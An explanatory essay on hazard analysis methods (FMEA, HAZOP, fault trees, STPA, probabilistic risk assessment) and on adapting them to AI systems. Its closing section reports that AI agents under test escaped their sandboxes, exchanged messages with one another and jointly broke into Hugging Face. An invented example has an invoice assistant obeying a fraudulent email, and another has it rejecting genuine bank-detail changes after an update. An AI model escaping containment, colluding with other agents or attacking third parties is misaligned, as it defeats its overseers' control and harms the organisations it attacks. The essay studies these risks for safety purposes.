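Listing a rare cause reliably takes many more people than listing a familiar one. Suppose each engineer has a 90% chance of thinking of a familiar cause and a 5% chance of thinking of a particular rare one. If five engineers make separate lists, at least one will almost certainly include the familiar cause, but there is only a 23% chance that any will include the rare one. It would take 45 engineers to raise that chance to 90%. These figures assume that the engineers think independently, but engineers who trained at the same company and read the same accident reports will tend to miss the same things, much as separate teams of programmers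 make similar mistakes. Studies of FMEA, a hazard analysis that people usually do in teams, have measured how much these lists differ in practice.

Safety engineers disagree about whether these experiments apply to professional review. Squair argued on the mailing list that diagrams in a safety case could hide omissions from reviewers just as the pruned trees had. A safety case is a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Patrick Graydon replied that the participants were using the tree to help with another task, not checking it, whereas a regulator or independent assessor is supposed to be a sceptical critic. He called the evidence "so weak as to be useless" for deciding whether regulators should rely on safety cases.

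Squair responded by citing a 2006 review by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, who found that evidence was missing from all three safety cases they examined. The case for European airspace did not consider how different geographical areas might affect each other. The case for a nuclear waste repository relied on expert judgement to select scenarios but did not record which ones the experts had rejected. Squair presumed that regulators had reviewed and approved all three.

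Graydon is right that estimating percentages is different from looking for errors, and the pruning experiments alone cannot show how a determined critic would do. The review is closer to real practice, but it covers only three cases and does not establish why the omissions survived. The reviewers may never have noticed them, or may have noticed them and thought them unimportant. Mehle's study is also relevant, because his mechanics were explicitly asked to find causes and still missed some. Squair suggested appointing a red team, a group whose only job is to find weaknesses in the system.

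People also tend to look for evidence that they are right. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up in twos, and kept proposing sets that did. Wason confirmed that each set followed the rule, which was only that the numbers had to increase. Testing 1, 2, 10 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

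In a 2024 article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), Will Sharpe applies this to teams that review chemical plants for hazards. He warns that an event may be plausible even if it has never happened, and advises teams to discuss how bad a scenario would be before they discuss how likely it is. Engineers can calculate the size of an explosion from what a tank contains, but can only guess at how often tanks explode. This order might also stop a team from dismissing a scenario as far-fetched before anyone has looked at its consequences. Sharpe has no data on whether teams that follow this advice find more hazards, and someone would still have to think of a scenario before the team could discuss it.

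### Why people overestimate rare deaths but forget rare causes

In another well-known set of experiments, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*) found that people overestimate small risks of death and underestimate large ones. This seems to conflict with people's tendency to leave rare dangers off their lists.

The researchers chose 41 causes of death, from botulism, which killed about one American in 100 million each year, to heart disease, which killed 360,000 in 100 million. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, saw 106 pairs of causes. They chose the more common cause in each pair and estimated how many times more common it was.

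They could usually pick the right cause if it was at least twice as common as the other, but they got some pairs with much larger differences wrong. Only 42% of the students knew that asthma killed more people than tornadoes, although it killed about 20 times as many. Most thought that botulism killed more people than lightning, which killed 52 times as many. Only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined.

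In the oddest result, 74% of the students and 44% of the League members thought smallpox was a more likely cause of death than smallpox vaccination. Smallpox had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, while vaccination still caused about four deaths per 100 million people each year.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how common memorable or heavily reported deaths are and underestimate "quiet killers". In another experiment, warning people about these biases did not help. Uncertainty probably also contributes to these errors. Someone who has little idea how many people die of botulism or heart disease will tend to guess a middling number for both, which is too high for botulism and too low for heart disease.

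The study does not conflict with the fault-tree experiments, because the researchers gave participants the causes. Participants read the word "botulism" on the page, so they did not have to think of it. The researchers also left out obscure and unfamiliar causes when they chose the 41. The study therefore measured how people estimate the frequency of a rare cause after it has been named for them, not how many rare causes they would name themselves.

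The same person can underestimate the long tail as a whole while overestimating each rare failure mode they consider. Suppose a machine has 20 rare failure modes, each of which causes 1% of its failures. An engineer would estimate that any one of them causes 3%, but can think of only two. The engineer will judge that rare failure modes cause 6% of failures, when they actually cause 20%. If a colleague then lists all 20, the engineer's estimates will add up to 60%.

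In a safety review, this could lead a team to spend too much on the few rare failures somebody has mentioned and nothing on the rest. For example, a widely reported accident from last year may lead to a new alarm and a training course, while an equally likely failure that has never made the news gets no attention.

### Learning odds from description and from experience

People also treat rare events differently depending on how they learned the odds. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered people a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. Among people who read a description of the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons on a screen and seeing what each one paid. Those who learned by pressing buttons generally gave less weight to the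 rarer outcome, which was winning nothing.

People list familiar causes partly because a few tries, like a short test, can easily miss a rarer outcome. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 21% chance of never seeing it pay nothing, even if it does so 20% of the time. Recent outcomes also tend to influence people more than older ones, so a bad result may influence them less after a run of good ones.

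Work experience is a small sample too. Suppose a dangerous failure happens at a chemical plant once in 100 years on average, and each engineer has worked at one such plant for 20 years. About 82% of the engineers will never have seen it. The other 18% will have seen it at least once, and if they relied on that experience alone, they would estimate its frequency to be at least five times the true figure. The average of all the engineers' estimates would be about right, but a hazard review usually involves only a handful of people. If five engineers from different plants attend, there is a 37% chance that none of them has seen the failure.

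Engineers can list a failure they have never seen if they have read about it happening at another plant. However, people often give a rare event too much weight after reading about it. When making a list, overestimating a rare failure mode is safer than leaving it out, because the team can look up or calculate its frequency.

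## How hazard analysis works and how much it finds

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to avoid relying on what a team happens to remember. The team goes through a system's parts, measurements or commands in a fixed order and asks how each could go wrong. Four common procedures, FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and STPA, examine a system in different ways and miss different hazards.

A small system can show how hazard analysis works. A pump feeds methanol, which is flammable, into a tank. A sensor measures the liquid level, and a controller starts the pump when the level drops to a low mark and stops it at a high mark. If the level rises past the high mark, a separate alarm sounds and an operator can switch the pump off by hand.

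### FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and writes down the ways each part could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. In a system that fills a tank, for example, the pump could fail to start, fail to stop, run too slowly or leak. The level sensor could stick at a low reading, and the controller would then leave the pump running until the tank overflowed. Hospitals use the same method on the steps of a patient's care, such as prescribing a drug.

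The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it would be, how often it is likely to happen and how hard it would be to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) argue in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that this multiplication is unsound because the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both get 192, but raising each severity by one point takes the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

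Analysts using FMEA also consider failures one at a time, so they miss combinations. They judge the stuck sensor tolerable because the alarm would warn the operator, and a broken alarm tolerable because it does not affect the liquid level. If both fail, the tank overflows without warning, but no line of the worksheet covers that combination.

### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) traces the liquid through a plant rather than examining each part. The chemical company ICI laid the basis for it in 1963. *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, by Haugen and Rausand, sets out the steps. The team divides the plant into nodes, such as a vessel or a length of pipe, and describes what should happen at each one. It then combines a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word to produce a deviation. For each deviation, the team identifies the causes, consequences and existing safeguards,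 and records any action needed.

Applied to the pipe that feeds the tank, the seven basic guide words might produce the following:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No methanol reaches the tank | Somebody closed the wrong valve |
| More | Methanol keeps flowing when the tank is full | The level sensor has stuck |
| Less | The tank fills too slowly | The pipe leaks |
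| As well as | Water arrives with the methanol | Another pipe connects to this one |
| Part of | Only some of a mixture arrives | One ingredient has settled out |
| Reverse | Methanol runs back towards the supply | The pump stops and no valve blocks the return |
| Other than | Cleaning fluid arrives instead | A driver connects the wrong hose |

An FMEA could easily miss the reverse flow, since no part has to break for it to happen and the system has no valve to prevent it. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers describe the two methods as complementary, with HAZOP covering how a process behaves and FMEA covering how equipment fails.

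Guide words make the list of deviations fairly complete, but the team still has to think of the causes. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues warn in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that a team can consider the right deviation and still miss what could cause it. They also note that the same scenario tends to come up several times, under different guide words or at neighbouring nodes. The repetition gives the team another chance to notice the scenario, but it also makes the meetings tedious, and bored people suggest fewer causes.

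### Fault trees

Fault trees, such as the one for a car that won't start, can also show how causes combine. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a Finnish review of methods for nuclear control systems, gives the example of two pumps that supply water to a tank. Either pump can supply enough water, so the supply fails only if both pumps fail. Under each pump, an OR gate joins four possible causes of failure, because any one of them is enough to stop the pump. An AND gate joins the two pumps at the top of the diagram.

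The analyst then finds the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that bring about the accident. Here each set pairs one cause from the first pump with one from the second, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 sets. If the causes are independent, each set's probability is the product of its causes' probabilities.

Fault trees can therefore handle joint conditions, but only when somebody has put every condition on the diagram. Suppose each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a job. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If they also share a power supply that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is about 100 times higher. An analyst who leaves out the power supply will get all 16 combinations right but underestimate the risk. Teikari gives an example of an unwise boundary, an analysis that assumes a nuclear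 plant will always have external power.

The analyst also has to choose the accident at the top of the tree. A tree for a tank running dry would not show how the same tank could overflow.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as problems of control. The analyst first defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the methanol tank, the loss might be a fire and the hazard methanol outside the tank. Next, the analyst draws the control structure: the operator, the controller and the pump, with the commands that pass between them and the measurements that come back. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

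- It is missing when the system needs it.
- It comes when it would cause harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

It is unsafe for the controller to fail to send "stop the pump" when the tank is full, or to send "start the pump" while a maintenance worker has the tank open. Finally, the analyst asks how each of these errors could happen, including when every part is working. For example, the controller might restart after a power cut and act on the last level it stored, although somebody has since topped up the tank by hand.

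Pasman and Rogers note that Leveson's approach can uncover harmful interactions between parts that all work correctly. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes a mild case at a Danish chemical plant, where a feed tank's pump had the same set point for starting and stopping. When the tank was nearly full, waves on the surface kept crossing that point, so the pump switched on and off several times. Rapid switching can damage a pump and release flammable liquid. The sensor, the controller and the pump all worked as specified, so an FMEA limited to broken parts would have missed the problem. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues fixed it by using two slightly different set points, but doubted whether a risk analysis should go into that much detail.

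In STPA, analysts examine only the commands on the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the cleaning crew, nothing in the procedure prompts them to ask what the crew might do. The last step is also open-ended, so analysts can fail to think of a cause, just as people did with the "all other problems" branch of a pruned fault tree. Teikari reports that STPA has found faults that older methods missed in some systems, but says that more independent experience with it would be desirable.

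### Why teams do not check every combination

Suppose a plant has seven nodes and a team considers 35 deviations at each, or 245 in all. At five minutes per deviation, the team would need about 20 hours. Checking all 29,890 pairs of deviations at the same rate would take almost 2,500 hours.

Teams therefore limit the combinations they consider. Taylor and colleagues aimed to ensure that no single equipment failure or operating error could cause a release of liquid or a similar accident. They extended this aim to double failures when they judged a failure especially likely. Such a limit is sensible when a team has only a few days of meetings, but it means that the team never discusses most combinations of conditions. A fault tree can identify the dangerous combinations without checking the harmless ones, but only for accidents and causes that somebody has already named.

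### Two hospital teams

A simple way to test a hazard analysis is to have two teams do it separately. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists. The teams also scored the failures very differently, so they would have disagreed about which ones to fix first.

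Capture–recapture uses the overlap to estimate roughly how many failures are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. For two lists of failures:

total failures ≈ (length of first list × length of second list) / failures on both

For the hospital teams, this gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. This report calculated that estimate from the teams' counts; it is not the researchers' finding. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all failures, its 50 are 34% of about 147. Together, the teams listed 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, or 56% of the estimated total, and missed about 64. Because the two lists shared only 17 failures, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 100 to 190.

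The formula assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is doubtful here. Both teams worked in the same trust, so they probably knew the same incidents and followed similar rules. Some failures are also much easier to think of than others. Suppose each team had a 60% chance of listing each of 45 obvious failures and a 5% chance of listing each of 460 obscure ones. On average, each team would list 50 failures and the two lists would share about 17, as in the study. The formula would still give a total close to 147, but the true number would be 505.

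Failures that neither team could have thought of don't affect the capture–recapture estimate, because the overlap between the teams' lists would be the same whether there were ten such failures or a thousand. The estimate therefore tends to be a minimum, and it falls furthest short when the teams tend to miss the same failures.

Some errors would instead make the estimate too high. The overlap would be too small if the researchers counted one failure twice because the teams described it in different words, or if one team concentrated on prescribing and the other on blood tests. These errors could offset some of the effect of shared blind spots, but the incident reports show that the teams had at least one in common.

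### Incidents that the teams did not list

Shebl and colleagues searched the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 52 reports about the two drugs, 22 concerned the kind of treatment the teams had analysed. Thirteen of these (59%) matched a failure the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by injection.

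Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of incident, so hazard analyses can leave out common failures as well as rare ones. Yet the teams had described the main steps of the process correctly. A researcher saw the same steps when she followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and also watched nurses prepare and give the drugs.

HAZOP might have helped, because it would have led the teams to combine "no" with "give the dose" and arrive at an omitted dose almost immediately. They might then have dismissed it as obvious or harmless, but they would have had to consider it.

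The 59% is an unreliable measure of coverage because there were only 22 incidents and hospital staff report a small fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system recorded about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports included 1% of prescribing errors. An omitted dose may be unusually easy to report because it leaves a gap on the patient's chart. A failure that nobody noticed could be missing from both the FMEA and the reports.

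The researchers also asked 56 other staff to check the lists, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One said the teams had overlooked important failures in checking for allergies and in recording patients' weight and age. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams consult audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. Doing so would have added the omitted doses to the lists, but not failures that had never happened or that nobody had reported.

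### Tests at chemical plants

The Finnish study *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) compared hazard analysis with a larger set of accidents. Suokas and Pyy collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven process plants and another 18 from an accident database. For each one, they identified the contributing factors and judged whether any of four methods would have found them in a plant-wide analysis. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, MORT (a checklist of management failings) and action error analysis (which goes through operators' tasks).

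Overall, they judged that the methods would have found 55% of the contributors. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the plant's state were the hardest to find.

These percentages depend on judgement, since Suokas and Pyy did not have teams analyse the plants before the accidents. Knowing what had happened makes it easy to believe that a method would have found the cause, so the real figures could be lower.

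How much safety a team gains from finding 55% of contributors depends on how the contributors combine. If an accident needs three of them and the team has an independent 55% chance of finding each, it has a 91% chance of finding at least one and a 17% chance of finding all three. Finding and fixing one may be enough to prevent the accident. But a team that sees a contributor on its own may judge it harmless and leave it unfixed, as with the broken alarm.

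Taylor and colleagues followed the Danish distillation unit from its design until it started up in November 1980. They measured an analysis by its completeness, defined as either the share of potential sources of risk it finds or the share of the expected loss it covers. An analysis that missed most of the sources could still cover most of the expected loss if the missing ones were rare and mild. In a related report, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) says that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

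The engineers began with a HAZOP, which led to 12 changes to the design. About half would have come up in later design work anyway. They then did an action error analysis, in which they went through the operating instructions and considered what would happen if an operator did each step too early, too late, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object or not at all. This led to 23 more changes. Finally, they spent 20 minutes on a checklist based on about 2,000 past accidents and found one more hazard.

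In principle, their HAZOP covered every disturbance in the plant, so they checked why the second analysis had found anything new. The main reason was that nobody had yet written the operating instructions when the HAZOP took place. The unit also worked in batches, so whether a valve should be open depended on the step. The HAZOP team had not considered that a valve might stay open from the previous step.

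The experiment also gives some evidence that prompts help. The engineers had earlier done a HAZOP of a chemical reactor that was never built. For the second HAZOP, they printed common causes on the worksheets. On the equipment the two designs shared, they recorded 9 disturbances in the first HAZOP and 19 in the second. The engineers thought the printed causes had helped most towards the end of long sessions, when people were running out of imagination and patience. They had also learned from the first analysis, so the prompts may not explain the whole increase.

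Another 20 problems turned up during final checks and start-up. Many were faulty parts and leaks that no analysis of drawings could have predicted, but one was serious. A single failure in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had noted a general version of this problem earlier and made some changes, but the note was ambiguous and nobody checked whether the changes had solved the problem.

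Another problem came from parts that worked as designed. A sensor stopped the flow of residue into a drum when the pointer on the scales reached 100 kg. Residue left in the pipe then drained into the drum and moved the pointer to 107 kg, past the sensor. If an operator pressed the button again, the sensor would not stop the flow and the drum could overfill.

A team could improve its completeness by listing everything imaginable, so Taylor and colleagues also measured discrimination, the share of listed risks that turn out to be real. Pasman and Rogers describe several attempts to automate HAZOP with computer rules. Only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one program, HAZID, were correct and useful, so engineers would have had to read between three and ten to find a good one.

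### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

Practitioners can reasonably reply that a HAZOP's results depend on how well the team carries it out. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, says that the method finds nearly all major accident scenarios if an experienced team has accurate drawings and applies it to every mode of operation. In its experience, most misses happen because the team considered only normal operation. It says that 70–80% of major accidents occur outside normal operation, and that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited failed to cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance properly.

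Haugen and Rausand's instructions tell teams to consider start-up, routine shutdown and emergency shutdown at every node. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore oil and gas operators, found that they handled such modes differently, and judged some of their procedures deficient. Maintenance errors were among the hardest contributors to find in the Finnish study, and the Danish engineers left repair and maintenance out of their analysis.

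A worker would never have the methanol tank open during normal operation, so a HAZOP of normal operation would not cover the pump starting while someone is inside. The plant may spend only a few days a year in maintenance, but many of its safeguards may be switched off on those days.

The consultancy also had pairs of expert teams carry out separate HAZOPs of the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. The hospital teams did far worse, each missing 66% of what the other listed. If the HAZOP teams missed major scenarios independently, both would miss only 0.25% of them.

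The consultancy gives no data for these trials, and it has a commercial interest in the method. Its teams also analysed the same unit, probably with the same drawings, so they could have shared blind spots, as the hospital teams did. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that skill and method matter. The hospital teams used FMEA, not HAZOP, and a hospital ward is much harder to diagram than pipework.

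Analysts also miss failures in routine operation, so neglected modes such as start-up and maintenance cannot explain every omission. Giving a patient a dose is among the most routine tasks in a hospital, yet neither hospital team listed a missed dose as a possible failure. The Danish pump switched on and off while the tank was filling, which is also a normal operation. Analysing start-up and maintenance is probably the cheapest improvement for a plant that has never done it, but it would not have found either of these failures.

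### Scenarios missing from the risk model

Some industries then estimate the probability of each scenario and add up the results, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The total leaves out any scenario missing from the model, so it tends to be too low. In a NASA-funded paper, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tried to estimate how much too low it is.

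Benjamin and colleagues used the Space Shuttle as their main example. In 1982, a consultancy used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing the crew on a flight at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Full risk models from 2003 to 2010 gave estimates between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. Analysts later used such a model to estimate the risk of each earlier flight, using what they had learned from the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk as if neither accident had happened. For the time just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the estimate made with hindsight was about five times the one made without it.

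Much of that gap came from underestimating dangers that engineers had already listed. Before the accidents, they knew that the rubber seals on the booster rockets could fail in cold weather and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they thought both were much less likely than they really were. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks "underappreciated" and combine them with unknown ones. A longer list of scenarios would help with the unknown risks, but to estimate the underappreciated ones, engineers needed better tests of how cold seals and falling foam behave.

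Nuclear reactors give a similar ratio. By the end of 2012, three accidents with core melting had occurred in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide, or about one every 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted one every 20,000. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as a known risk, but say the study left out important features of the other two accidents. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, and at Chernobyl, operators took actions that analyses of the time did not cover.

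Three accidents are a small sample. If the prediction had been right, there would have been a 4% chance of seeing at least three. Also, the study was about American reactors, so an accident at a Soviet plant is weak evidence against it.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that for a complex system with little or no operating history, the unknown and underappreciated risks together are typically four times as large as the known ones. They propose adding a margin to the modelled risk. The margin is zero for systems that have flown at least 125 times and show evidence that the risk has levelled off. It rises to as much as nine times the known risk for new technology that a rigid organisation develops under extreme time pressure. If NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew and the margin is four times the modelled risk, the modelled scenarios can have a combined probability of no more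 than 1 in 500.

This method quantifies Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category, but it assumes that repairs reduce unlisted risks in proportion to known ones. Because the margin is a multiple of the known risk, halving the known risk also halves the margin for unlisted failures. Benjamin and colleagues justify this by pointing out that many fixes also protect against failures other than the one that prompted them. After the loss of *Columbia*, astronauts began photographing the orbiter's surface to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They accept that a narrow fix would not have this effect. Replacing one unreliable valve, for example, lowers the modelled risk and the margin but leaves the unlisted failures as likely as before.

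## Listing the failure modes of AI systems

Every hazard analysis described so far starts from an account of how the system should work. A HAZOP team knows that a pipe should carry methanol forwards, so it can ask what would happen if the methanol flowed backwards. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot that also writes software and searches the web, has no single correct output. One user wants a poem and the next wants help with a tax return, so guide words such as "more" and "reverse" have nothing definite to apply to.

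The possible inputs are also far more varied. A level sensor sends its controller one number, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ (10⁴⁰⁰) possible 100-word messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to go through. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, also take in web pages, files and sometimes messages from other agents.

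A HAZOP of a distillation unit stays useful as long as the unit doesn't change. But developers keep retraining AI models and releasing new ones, and a failure that the old model never produced may be common in the new one. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They add that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but cannot easily break a neural network into working parts.

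AI systems also have a short accident record. Analysts could compare the Reactor Safety Study's prediction with 15,080 reactor-years of operation. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the evaluation organisation METR recently documented dozens of incidents involving AI agents across the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Analysts could use a log to estimate how much they have not yet seen, using the Good–Turing method, although each new model would make the estimate less reliable.

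### Khlaaf's objection to component methods

Some AI researchers have proposed borrowing FMEA and similar methods from hardware engineering. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that these methods do not suit AI because they assume that parts fail at random, as when radiation damages a circuit. Engineers can measure how often each part fails this way and plan around it. Software fails because of design mistakes, such as letting two sections of a program change the same value at the same moment, and each mistake remains until somebody changes the design.

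Engineers can predict even less about a machine learning system's behavior from its design, because they decide how the model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf says that the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal proof and comprehensive testing, therefore do not carry over, and that replacements are missing or unfinished.

She also objects to equating safety with a system doing what its makers intend. Safety engineers ask what harm a system could do even when it meets its specification. An analyst who lists only departures from intended behaviour will miss those harms. For example, a system that writes casino advertisements could work exactly as intended and still persuade people to gamble away their savings.

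Khlaaf's point about random failure is a stronger objection to the numbers in an FMEA than to its list of failures. The two hospital teams each got a long list from FMEA, although most failures in patient care are mistakes rather than worn-out parts. A team could also list failures in the steps around an AI model, such as fetching a document or checking a user's permissions. Khlaaf accepts that component methods have a place inside a broader analysis, and cites a case in which an invalid number in an AI system's software caused uncontrolled acceleration. But the model itself would probably get only one row on the worksheet, "gives a wrong or harmful answer", and that row would cover most of the failures the team wanted to find.

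To narrow the question, Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain for each use of an AI system. Developers of self-driving cars already do this to specify the conditions in which a car should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. For an AI system, the domain would cover the application, the people involved, the routes by which data enters and leaves, the characteristics that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. Analysts would have to consider every category, including those that seem to pose no risk, much as a HAZOP team has to consider every guide word.

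Khlaaf calls evaluating a general model's safety "intractable" without such a definition, because the model has too many uses. She points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. But a list based on intended uses can miss other things people do with the system. For example, a school might approve a chatbot as a maths tutor after a careful analysis that doesn't cover pupils asking it about chest pains.

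### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues agree that component methods fall short. They say a fault tree can be inadequate because an AI system may fail by a route that no analyst has drawn. But they want to assess general-purpose systems without first restricting them to one use, so they adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and space engineers use.

Assessors begin with aspects of the system instead of its parts. An aspect can be a capability, an area of knowledge, an affordance (something the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as send email) or a part of society that the system affects. Assessors use these categories to look for hazards. They then trace risk pathways, the chains of cause and effect that lead from an aspect of the system to harm in society, working in both directions.

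An invented example shows how this can produce scenarios. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same AI assistant to handle their invoices. It can read email, it knows bookkeeping, and it has permission to change a supplier's bank details. An assessor notices that the assistant reads messages from strangers and can also redirect money, and works forwards from there:

1. A fraudster emails a company, posing as a supplier that has changed banks.
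2. The assistant updates the supplier's bank details.
3. Nobody notices before the next payment, which goes to the fraudster.
4. The same email works on the supplier's other customers, and the supplier cannot pay its staff.

The assessor then starts from the unpaid staff and works backwards, asking what else could have stopped the supplier's income. The developer might have updated the assistant to be warier of fraud, so that it now rejects genuine changes of bank details and keeps sending money to closed accounts. The forward search would probably have missed this scenario because it started with a fraudster, and here nobody does anything dishonest.

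The next step is estimation. Because new AI systems have little history, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. In the fraud example, an assessor might put the yearly chance that a company receives such an email at between 0.1 and 1, the chance that the assistant acts on it at between 0.001 and 0.01, and the chance that nobody notices in time at between 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the ends of the bands gives each company's yearly risk:

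- low end: 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001
- high end: 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Across 10,000 companies, the expected number of successful frauds is between one every ten years and 100 a year. This range spans a factor of a thousand because each of the three bands behind it spans a factor of ten, and a longer pathway would give an even wider range. The estimate could still justify a safeguard that takes little effort, such as a phone call to confirm new bank details. It doesn't show how the frauds would cluster, though. All 10,000 assistants are copies of one model and will tend to treat the same email alike, so there might be no losses for years and then thousands in a week.

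The categories serve as prompts, but the assessor still has to think of each hazard, as with the causes in a HAZOP. Twenty entries in each of the four categories would give 160,000 combinations (20⁴), and a team that spent five minutes on each would need more than 13,000 hours. Wisakanto and colleagues propose sampling the hazards. They acknowledge that no current method can completely guarantee safety, but claim that a systematic search should do better than the usual practice, in which assessors pick from commonly cited hazards.

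### How much published lists cover

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, measured how much of the field each published list covers. They searched more than 17,000 records, took recommendations from experts, and found 74 documents with a framework for classifying AI risks. They extracted 1,725 entries from these documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm.

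On average, a framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, or a third, with coverage ranging from one subdomain to 20. The average has hardly moved as the collection has grown. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that frameworks in the repository's first version mentioned 34% of its 23 subdomains on average, and that the fullest mentioned 70%.

Frameworks tend to cover the same subjects. More than three-quarters discuss failures of AI systems themselves, and a similar share discuss social, economic or environmental harm. Only 7% mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. Combining several frameworks therefore adds less coverage than one might expect. Five picked at random from the 74 would have only about a 30% chance of including one that mentions multi-agent risks.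 The frameworks also differ in how much they cover each stage of a system's life. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues classified, 62% occur after a system's release and 13% before it.

Some of the scores are low because the documents have a narrow scope. Thirteen of them deal only with large language models, so they need not discuss the dangers of robots. In other ways, the measurement overstates coverage. A framework that mentions cyberattacks gets credit for the whole subdomain of "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", however many failure modes it leaves out. The subdomains also come from the published frameworks, so, as in the study of the university parking shortage, the measurement doesn't count anything that all the sources missed.

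The collection's size is also a poor guide to the number of risks. An update in December 2025 added nine frameworks and about 200 entries, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). But many frameworks describe the same danger in different words, so the number of distinct risks must be well below 1,725.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. That would be an easy way to notice that a review had skipped a subject. Khlaaf objected that earlier catalogues do not show how a harm applies to a particular system or how an engineer would find it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository also does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact.

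### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, several familiar risks interacted when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open internet connection.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

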